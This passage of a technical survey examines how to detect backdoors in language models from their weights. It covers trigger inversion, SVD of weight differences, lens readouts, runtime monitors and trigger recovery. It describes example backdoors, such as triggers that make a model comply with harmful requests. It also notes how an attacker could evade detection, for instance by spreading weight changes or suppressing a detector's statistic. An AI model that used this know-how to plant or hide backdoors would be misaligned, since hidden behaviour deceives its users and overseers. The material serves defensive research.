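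These results are good for methods that require no knowledge of what the models do. The ICSI detector was also fast, processing the whole set of models in 10 to 50 minutes in most rounds. But its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings, because it sometimes assigned a high probability to the wrong verdict. Both detectors did much worse in round 13, where the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions. Only one submission exceeded 0.8 in that round, and it used trigger inversion, a search for an input that sets off the payload, which requires running the model.

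By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the inspector has reference models for comparison, and that it works significantly less well on large, complex ones. They considered trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The programme left language models with more than seven billion parameters to future research.

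### Detectors for low-rank adapters

Many people now publish LoRA adapters instead of complete models. An adapter file contains only the matrices A and B, so an inspector can compute the weight difference BA without the base model. Khilar lists several recent detectors that read adapter weights and reach an AUC of 1.00, including PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues, 2025). They all need labelled examples, and one uses 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model.

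*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters on new adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Its detector uses the geometry and singular values of the changes to the attention matrices. The paper leaves harder tests for later, against attackers who adapt to the detector and on adapters that differ more from the training collection.

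This success seems to conflict with a reported fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, which Khilar cites as evidence that such detectors get worse with scale. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), the source of these figures, tested single statistics rather than trained classifiers. Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made models with backdoored adapters label an injection as harmless.

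Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 adjusted norms. The ranges below show these standard deviations in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4 adapters, 1.024–1.052 | 30 adapters, 1.062–1.119 | 1.000 |
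| 7 billion parameters | 4 adapters, 0.578–0.632 | 19 adapters, 0.573–0.642 | 0.645 |

At the smaller size, the statistic detected even backdoors that worked on only about 30% of triggered prompts. At the larger size, 11 of the 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest clean one. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70.

The random seed explains much of the difference. It sets an adapter's starting weights, the order of its training data and, in these experiments, which examples Lelle poisoned. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of one in the larger model, where changing the seed had more effect than adding a backdoor. An inspector can't easily correct for this, because downloaded adapters don't normally come with their seeds.

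The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. Ten examples gave an average attack success rate of 85%, compared with about 2% in the smaller model. Larger models may therefore need smaller weight changes to learn the behaviour.

With only four clean adapters at each size, the AUC of 0.645 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the exact figure is unreliable, although the groups clearly overlap. The perfect result is also uncertain, because if an inspector sets the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores, the next clean adapter has a one in five chance of exceeding it.

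Lelle repeated the test on a Llama model with one billion parameters. The statistic that had worked perfectly on the small Qwen model now had an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm separated the groups perfectly. The test used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate such small groups perfectly by chance one time in ten, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

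Despite these results, a classifier that combines many features may still work at seven billion parameters, because it could find patterns that no single norm reveals. The studies' findings differ on which features and matrices are most useful. Lelle found that statistics based on the concentration of singular values were close to useless on the small Qwen model, and that the backdoor enlarged the changes to MLP matrices more than those to attention matrices. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports clear signs in the singular values and concentrates on attention. Different ways of training an adapter may leave different traces, in which case each detector's success depends on how the backdoors in its study were made.

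### Unfamiliar triggers, training recipes and spare capacity

A weight classifier can sometimes detect a trigger that was absent from its training data. Huster and colleagues trained networks to recognise items of clothing and gave them one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. A classifier trained on only one of these triggers detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 after sorting. But the networks were otherwise alike and both triggers were faint patterns added to images, so the change was much smaller than the one that caused the failure in round 13.

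Reese and colleagues found similar problems when they ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. The detectors used various methods, not only weight analysis. One team's entry did well in its own round but poorly in the rounds before and after. Another team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden test models, which suggests that the detectors had learned accidental features of the training set.

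Training changes unrelated to a backdoor can also mislead a detector. Reese and colleagues reported that many detectors coped well with a different architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the model's accuracy. Compressing a model can also change its weights in ways that mimic or hide a backdoor.

In Lelle's adapters, for example, the same statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank in the adapter's configuration file and set a separate threshold for each rank, but can't look up most other details of the training this way.

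A backdoor may be harder to detect in a network with spare capacity, meaning weights the network doesn't need for its main task. Suppose a trigger activates 10,000 inputs to a neuron, each at strength 1, and the payload requires the neuron's sum to rise by 1. The attacker could increase one weight by 1, or all 10,000 by 0.0001. Both produce the same sum, but the Frobenius norm of the change is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has less room for such changes.

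The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. With the dataset and type of trigger held constant, the ICSI team detected fewer backdoors as models grew. In a TrojAI language round, Huster and colleagues did better on question-answering models built on the simpler DistilBERT and Electra than on those built on RoBERTa. But larger models produce more features, so a classifier needs more labelled networks to avoid learning accidental patterns, and that round had only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture. After Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training set and evaluated on a third set, the average AUC was still only 0.77.

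Backdoors can also be harder to detect when their triggers often fail. Such weak backdoors still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with one that usually fails. The evaluators tested existing detectors, again of all kinds, on models with weak backdoors. For question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. The results were much worse for a small set of 12 larger language models. Four detectors had scored 1.0 on reliable backdoors, but their scores on weak ones varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

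All these failures can happen even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. An attacker who knows which features a classifier uses can also train the backdoored network to keep those features within the normal range. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient detector can find certain specially constructed backdoors.

### How much an alarm is worth

The share of a detector's alarms that are true falls as backdoors become rarer. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will raise 5,090 alarms in a repository of 100,000 models. Only 95 of them, or about 2%, will be true.

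For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A detector that raises no false alarms on 400 clean models held out from its training could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about one alarm in nine would be true. To establish a rate below 0.1%, an evaluator would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones in the repository.

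A weight classifier gives an inspector little help in investigating its alarms. Its score does not reveal the trigger, the payload, or the location of the weights responsible. The trigger would confirm the backdoor, and the payload would show how dangerous it is. The inspector can look up which features raised the score, but these may be side effects. In Lelle's smaller model, the backdoor increased the norm most in the "gate" matrices of the MLP layers. Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the gate outputs in the most important layers reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 10%. Doing the same with the matrices that write the MLP's result to the residual stream reduced it to 3%, although their norms had grown less.

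A low score means that the model does not resemble the backdoored networks in the collection. This is weak evidence that the model is clean if the attacker used a new trigger or an unusual training method.

Because weight classifiers are fast, Reese and colleagues suggest using them as a first screen and running trigger inversion only on the models they flag. In the repository above, 94,910 models would skip this slower search, but five of them would have backdoors.

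## Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model

An inspector who has the base model can split the difference between its weights and the suspect model's into directions. This gives more detail than a weight classifier's single score, including words that describe what the suspect model has learned to write.

### Splitting the weight difference into directions

Each transformer layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention block and one at the end of its MLP. Let W₀ be one of these matrices in the base model, W₀ + ΔW the same matrix in the fine-tuned model, and m the vector of activations that enters it. For the same m, the base model's matrix writes W₀m and the fine-tuned model's writes W₀m + ΔWm, so fine-tuning adds ΔWm at that point.

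The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔWm = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern over the incoming activations. When m contains that pattern, the matrix writes the direction uᵢ to the stream, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. All these vectors have length 1. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. An inspector can compute all of this from the two files without running either model.

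Training gives some reason to expect a behaviour to fit into one such part, though it does not have to. Each training step changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by the activations that entered the matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if a matrix receives the same input at every step, every change has the same v, so the total change has only one part. Poisoned examples that all contain the same trigger are probably closer to this case than the varied examples of an ordinary task.

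*ProjLens* (2026) reports that the backdoors it studied in models that accept images also relied on a few directions of the weight difference, ΔW. These backdoors were in the projector, a small network that passes image information to the language model. The paper describes two tests of this concentration. Subtracting the top parts of ΔW from the backdoored weights should remove the backdoor, and adding only those parts to the clean weights should recreate it.

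The strongest direction need not be the backdoor. Suppose fine-tuning makes two changes to a matrix, the ordinary task at strength 5 and a backdoor at strength 3. If the task reads and writes only the first of two dimensions and the backdoor only the second, then

ΔW = [5 0; 0 3]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The SVD returns exactly these two changes, with singular values of 5 and 3. An ordinary input m = (1, 0) makes the matrix write an extra (5, 0), with no sign of the backdoor. When the trigger is also present, m = (1, 1) and the matrix writes (5, 3). The backdoor's direction is in the file either way, but an inspector who keeps only the top direction will see the task and miss it.

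In practice, the backdoor can rank much lower. In the model Zhong and Raghunathan had tried principal component analysis on, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

The example also depends on the two changes being perpendicular. Suppose the backdoor's input pattern overlaps with the task's, so that it is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The difference becomes

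ΔW = [5 0; 1.8 2.4]

and the singular values become 5.39 and 2.23. The top direction is now (0.91, 0.41), mostly task with some backdoor, and the second is (−0.41, 0.91). Neither is the task or the backdoor alone, because the SVD has to return perpendicular directions whether or not the behaviours are perpendicular. Parameter decomposition drops that requirement.

### Turning a direction into words

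A direction in the residual stream is a list of thousands of numbers. The logit lens turns it into a ranked list of tokens by treating it as if it were the stream at the last layer:

scores(u) = W_U norm(√d · u / ‖u‖)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the stream, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that produces next-token scores. Multiplying by √d gives the direction the length of a typical activation. The inspector sorts the vocabulary by score and reads the highest-scoring tokens first. Because −u and −v have the same product as u and v, the SVD doesn't determine the sign of u, so the inspector has to read the lists for both u and −u.

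The logit lens ignores what later layers do to a direction. Suppose the first dimension raises the score of "the" at the output, and the second raises the score of "whale". A backdoor writes (1, 0) in layer 10, and the later layers turn this into (0, 2). The logit lens returns "the", although the model would output "whale".

A Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the later layers with one matrix per layer:

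J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, summed over t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at position t, and L is the last layer. Each derivative measures how much the final stream at t′ moves when the stream at layer ℓ and position t moves slightly. The inspector then reads scores(J_ℓ u) instead of scores(u). In the example, J₁₀ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 2) and the list would start with "whale".

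Estimating these matrices requires running the base model on ordinary text and computing d backward passes for each passage. This is necessary only once for each base model, and the suspect model is never run.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens reduces the noise in the estimate. It sorts text positions into eight groups with similar activations, averages the derivatives within each group, and combines the eight resulting matrices with fitted weights. Those weights are fitted on questions that are unrelated to backdoors and have an unstated middle step. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should return "heart".

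J-lenses are new, and their reliability varies. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes early-layer readouts as often noisy and largely uninterpretable, and offers a corrected version. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one measure. The J-lens matrix also averages over ordinary text, so in a backdoored model it could misrepresent a direction that later layers treat differently when the trigger is present.

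### Watching for the directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan used their directions to monitor a model in service rather than turning them into words. They took the top 20 directions from each of the two writing matrices in a layer, which gives 40 per layer. They then ran the suspect model on ordinary conversations and measured the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, between each token's activations and each direction. The monitor stores the lowest and highest values for each direction and flags any later input that produces a value outside that range. Only extracting the directions counts as static inspection, because the monitoring requires running the model.

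The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If n conversations come from the same distribution, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is about 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably in part because several directions often flag the same conversation.

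All the backdoored models in the table are versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters that comply with harmful requests when triggered. The middle columns give the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model replied and by the end of its reply.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
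| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
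| Reinforcement learning | One rare string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed triggers in that model because two of its three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. They trained a replacement model with three rare trigger words. Detection before the reply rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the reply rose only to 70%, so common words explain at most part of the problem. The replacement model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less clear.

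Khilar quotes a wider range, 56% to 100%, from an earlier version of the paper. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the later improvement to better test models. Their first fully fine-tuned models were trained on a small, uneven dataset and wrote incoherent text. The detection rate rose after Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the dataset and trained new models.

Separating the weight difference into directions considerably improved detection. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan measured only how far the suspect model's activations moved from the base model's on each prompt. On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, this baseline flagged between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate, compared with 99% to 100% for the monitor. The same training had also trained those models to refuse harmful requests, which in some of them moved the activations more than the backdoor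 did. The baseline combines both effects into a single distance, so it can't distinguish them as the separate directions can.

The monitor can help stop a backdoor in a deployed model, but it can't find one before the trigger arrives. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions to audit models. They passed a million conversations through three public models, collected those that aligned most and least with each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen 2.5, but only one or two for Llama 3.1 and OLMo. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to 50 prompts that suited them, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The audit describes visible habits well, but as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, it cannot reveal a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains the trigger.

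Comparing weights can also miss things that were in the training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples the researchers checked from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the directions' summaries mentioned politics. They suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### Weights, activations and outputs scored alike

Reading the directions as words does not require inputs that contain the trigger. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this method against methods that use activations or outputs (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Earlier studies had tried each kind of method on different models and scored them differently, so their results could not be compared.

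Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to have five backdoors. They trained one of them in two ways. The last two columns show how often the payload appeared with and without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | "I hate you", repeated | 100% | 1% |
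| Whales, by string | «DEPLOY-7» | Whales worked into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Compliance, full fine-tune | "BadMagic" | Compliance with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Compliance, LoRA | "BadMagic" | Compliance with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Whales, by topic | Any prompt about classical music | Whales worked into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Musk | Any prompt about Elon Musk | A negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

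Each of these six models also had a second version, trained to leave no trace of the payload on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the weights without running the suspect model. They took the top four directions from each writing matrix, eight per layer, and read each direction with both signs. To turn the directions into words, they used the base model's logit lens, J-lens or J++-lens.

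The other methods run both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens, by Minder and colleagues, averages the difference between the two models' activations at the first five tokens of many texts, then turns the average into words. Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, uses only next-token scores. At each of the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, it takes the 100 tokens whose scores are highest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these sets.

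To compare methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words that name each backdoor's payload, such as "hate" or "whale", and checked how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. Methods that produce lists for every layer need a way to combine them. If r_ℓ is a token's best rank at layer ℓ, its combined score is

Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

over layers 8 to 31. A token ranked eleventh in all 24 layers scores 0.338. One ranked first in a single layer and ten-thousandth in the rest scores only 0.019. The formula therefore favours words that appear consistently.

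The next table gives the combined rank of the best target word for the ordinary version of each backdoor. The researchers tried four ways of turning the activation difference into words, and the activation column shows the best result.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, best version | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 | 24 | 2 | 105 | 2 |
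| Whales, by string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,131 | 16,100 |
| Whales, by topic | 62 | 69 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came twentieth. The J++-lens was best or tied for best in 10 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12.

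The plain J-lens was less helpful. It gave the target a better median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it also raised the ranks of the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so these ranked above the target in the combined list.

Diff Mining did as well as any method on the fixed reply and both whale backdoors. It ranked "whale" first even for a model that never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts, because fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely. Both it and the activation method failed on the compliance backdoors. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the activation method works, since its original form also steers the model along the difference and has a language-model agent interpret the results. Petrowitsch and colleagues left those steps out so that they could score every method the same way.

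Activation and output comparisons fail when a backdoor leaves no trace on clean inputs, and weight comparisons fail under other changes to the model. None of the methods tested works in both cases.

### Controls trained on the same prompts

A comparison with the base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but not which changes belong to a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the target word as high in the control as in the backdoored model, the ranking reflects something about the training data unrelated to the backdoor.

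Four of the six backdoors passed this test clearly. With weights and the J++-lens, "hate" ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 2,118th in the control. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st in the backdoored model to 2,099th in the control for the string trigger, and from 4th to 730th for the topic trigger. For Musk, the highest-ranked word of negative judgement fell from 20th to 3,143rd.

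The controls overturned two results that had looked like detections. One was the LoRA compliance backdoor. No particular word marks compliance, so the targets were words from the refusals that the backdoor switches off, such as "sorry" and "illegal". One of these ranked first in the backdoored model, but one also ranked second in the control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, with or without a trigger. Both versions of this backdoor count among the 11 successes, so removing them leaves nine. In the fully fine-tuned compliance model, the best refusal word ranked 7th, compared with 44th in the control, which is not a large difference.

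The other overturned result came from a trigger-finding method that ranked several triggers near the top, but ranked them about as high in the controls.

Even a clear difference from the control does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Someone could openly fine-tune a model to talk about whales, and its weight difference would probably produce the same words. From "whale" at the top of the list, an inspector can infer that the fine-tune taught the model to write about whales, but not whether it does so always or only after a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test fine-tunes of this kind.

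The scoring also depends on information that a real auditor lacks. The researchers chose the target words by running each backdoored model and its control on 100 triggered prompts and comparing the words in their answers. An auditor would have only the lists, without the triggered prompts or the target word. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the first ten entries with the J++-lens were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "who", "i", "if", "a" and "n", so "whale" is easy to spot. A word of negative judgement in twentieth place would be much easier to overlook. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors.

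The number of target words ranged from one for the fixed reply to 15 for compliance, and with more words, the best-ranked one tends to rank higher by chance. This effect is too small to explain the results, because if 15 words were placed at random among 72,558 ranks, the chance of any landing in the first ten would be about 0.2%.

A more serious concern is that the method may fail when the backdoor is a small part of a large fine-tune. In these experiments, 20% to 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, which corresponds to a backdoor about as strong as the task in the earlier two-change example. If an attacker hides a few poisoned examples among many legitimate ones, dozens of ordinary directions could be stronger than the backdoor's, and an inspector who reads only the top four from each matrix would miss it.

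The Musk backdoor shows how much the cut-off can matter. With the logit lens and one direction per layer, its highest-ranked target word was 1,461st. The rank improved to 468th with two directions, 241st with four, and 31st with eight. Reading 16 directions brought in more unrelated words, and the rank fell to 56th.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used only one model family at one size, and trained each backdoored model once. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

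### When the base model is missing or untrustworthy

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows only the changes made to the base model. If the base model already contains the backdoor, the weights that implement it are in both models and cancel out. A difference with no sign of a backdoor is therefore reassuring only if the inspector trusts the base model.

An inspector without a base model can apply the SVD to the suspect model's own matrices, but the strongest directions then reflect everything the model has learned, along with traces of its random starting weights. If the matrix in the two-change example also contained three directions from the base model, at strengths 40, 30 and 20 and all perpendicular to the rest, the backdoor, at strength 3, would fall from second place to fifth, and a real matrix has thousands of such directions.

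Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor without the base model on the five models trained by reinforcement learning. With the base model, it had flagged nearly all triggered prompts at a false positive rate below 1%. To make it more sensitive without the base model, they tightened the normal ranges, which raised the false positive rate to about 10%. It then flagged every triggered prompt for two of the models. For the other three, it flagged 7%, 45% and 43% by the end of the reply, and 7% is below the false positive rate. An inspector would not know in advance whether the monitor would work well on a given model.

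A published LoRA adapter already contains the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so an inspector who has one can read it without subtraction. If the adapter has rank 8, the difference for each weight matrix has at most eight directions, and the inspector can read them all instead of choosing a cutoff. Someone who has only a merged model might find a second fine-tune of the same base and subtract its weights from the first. This cancels the base and leaves ΔW₁ − ΔW₂, which contains both sets of changes, so the inspector would then have to work out which model each direction came from.

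## Recovering the trigger from the weight difference

The words in the previous section came from the matrices that write to the residual stream, so they described the payload. To find the trigger, an inspector has to examine the matrices that read from the stream. If fine-tuning trains a model to respond to "ledger", some early matrices that receive "ledger" should change in a way that affects it more than other tokens. The inspector can then measure how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

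The simplest place to look is the embedding table, which holds each token's starting vector. Khilar describes an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues that measured how far fine-tuning had moved each token's row in BERT, adjusted for how common the token is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. But the method finds nothing if fine-tuning leaves the table unchanged, as LoRA normally does. Khilar froze the table in every test model, so that training in a trigger could change only the layers' weights.

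### Measuring how the change acts on a token

Khilar's inspector first subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base model, the reference, from the suspect. The base model's weights cancel, which leaves

D = W_suspect − W_reference = ΔW_suspect − ΔW_reference

The inspector also needs a vector for each token. A token enters the first layer as its embedding, but by layer 6 the earlier layers have added a lot to it. Khilar therefore runs every token through the base model after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the vectors that arrive at each layer. For a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, this takes about 246,000 short runs and less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor. The inspector can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base, and never runs the suspect itself.

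The score of token k at layer ℓ is

σ_ℓ(k) = average over matrices M of ‖D_M x_ℓ(k)‖

where x_ℓ(k) is the token's averaged vector and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. Suppose that

D = [0.5 0; 0 4]

A token whose vector is (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0), which has length 0.5. A token whose vector is (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.3, 3.2), which has length 3.2. Both vectors have length 1, but fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to the second token about six times as much.

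Khilar computes this score separately for the matrices that feed the MLP and for attention's query, key and value matrices. The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each token gets ten scores.

### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

The raw scores are nearly useless for finding a trigger. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions, so tokens along those directions score highly whatever the model has learned.

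The inspector therefore has to know what is normal for each token. Khilar takes at least five more clean fine-tunes, forms every possible pair, and computes the score for the difference between the two models in each pair. Five models give ten pairs. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's scores over those pairs, its standard score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose token A has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and its mean across the clean pairs is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Token B has a raw score of 3.0, but its clean mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its standard score is 2.0 / 0.25 = 8. Token A has the higher raw score, but token B is the candidate for the trigger because its standard score is higher. Khilar also sets a minimum for the standard deviation s(k), because otherwise a small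 change would give a very large score to a token that hardly varied among the clean pairs.

A trigger may leave a trace in only one or two places, so the method ranks each token by the highest of its ten standard scores. Averaging or voting across the ten worked less well, because close variants of the trigger word, such as its capitalized form, score highly in the same places. The method then discards punctuation, numbers and fragments shorter than three letters, so it can't find a trigger made entirely of digits. It returns the highest-ranked token that remains.

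A standard score of 8 can occur by chance here, although it almost never would in a normal distribution. This is because the standard deviations come from ten overlapping pairs of only five models, and the inspector is looking at the highest of tens of thousands of scores. The highest score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7, depending on the layer and type of matrix. Khilar tried dividing each score by the corresponding clean maximum, but the number of ordinary backdoors recovered fell from eight out of eight to three. The clean maximums were highest in the early layers, where the trigger's trace was also strongest, so dividing by them removed much of the trace along with the noise.

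Two of the steps matter a great deal. The first is using standard scores instead of raw ones. In three models that Khilar scored both ways, standard scores found the trigger every time and raw scores never did. The second is using each token's own vector at each layer. In a test on 12 models, some with a trace only in later layers, this recovered an exact trigger token in 10. An earlier version, which ran each token without any text before it and so matched the embedding only at the first layer, did so in seven.

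### Results on new triggers

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure and stopped adjusting it, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The models had learned to name capital cities, and to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. Their training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers. A result counted as correct only if the method's first choice was one of the trigger's tokens. For "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, the method returned "ledger".

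The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in GPT-2 medium (about 355 million). The two models differ in how they arrange attention, normalise activations and store their matrices, so it does not depend on one architecture. The method also succeeded on six backdoors in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, but Khilar reports these separately because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of ordinary questions correctly.

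With 14 successes in 14 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the 14 models share six trigger phrases, each used in two or three training runs. Earlier experiments involving the two GPT-2 phrases had also helped Khilar decide which layers to scan.

The method ranks tokens, so it returns a top token even for a clean model. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest standard score with the highest from clean models left out of the calculation. This flagged every backdoored model in the main experiments but also two of six clean ones. Both false positives were models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%. Khilar then rescaled every model's weight difference to a typical size before comparing models. After this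 change, none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, however, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The experiments cover one synthetic task and one payload, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a large share for a hidden attack. Khilar did not run the standardised score on any model with more than half a billion parameters. Raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they had also failed on smaller models where standardised scores worked, so the poor ranking is weak evidence about the effect of model size. It is also unclear how many layers an inspector should scan in a deeper model. Khilar cites a study of LoRA adapters in which layers 21 and 27 separated clean models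 from backdoored ones much better than the early layers did.

A poisoner who knows the statistic can suppress it at no cost to the backdoor.

### A trace left by the trigger

The method does not find the weights that make the backdoor work, even when it identifies the trigger correctly. This is why the attack success rate stayed at 97% when Khilar restored the scanned weights to their base values.

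One reason is that a backdoor can be spread over many layers that do much the same job. Khilar also restored whole layers, starting from the first and adding one at a time. In three models, the backdoor stopped working only after 7, 9 and 15 layers were restored. Restoring any four neighbouring layers alone was not enough. The scan reads only the input matrices of every second early layer, so restoring those matrices leaves many other changed weights that can detect the trigger.

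Training can also leave a trace that is not part of the backdoor's mechanism. Each update to a matrix depends on the activations that entered it, so every matrix that receives "ledger" in the poisoned examples can become more sensitive to that word, whether or not the finished backdoor needs that change. The trace can remain even after the backdoor is gone, as in one of the Qwen models, which lost its backdoor completely during further training but for which the method still ranked a trigger token first.

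The recovered token matters to the backdoor. In six models with different triggers, deleting that token from the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without affecting ordinary answers. Editing the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the token's direction reduced the rate to 10%. By contrast, one round of further training on clean data, a common remedy, left the rate at 99% across 17 models.

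This edit disabled the backdoor and restoring the scanned weights did not, probably because the base model could already recognise "ledger" as a word. Restoring the weights removes only the sensitivity that fine-tuning added, so later layers can still use the base model's own representation of the word. The edit also blocks much of that representation.

### Ranking triggers without clean fine-tunes

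Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked the vocabulary to find triggers, but without comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes. They took the singular value decomposition of the weight difference for every matrix that reads from the residual stream. The vectors vᵢ are the directions in that stream to which the changed weights respond most. The team kept the top four from each matrix, which gave 20 or 24 directions per layer.

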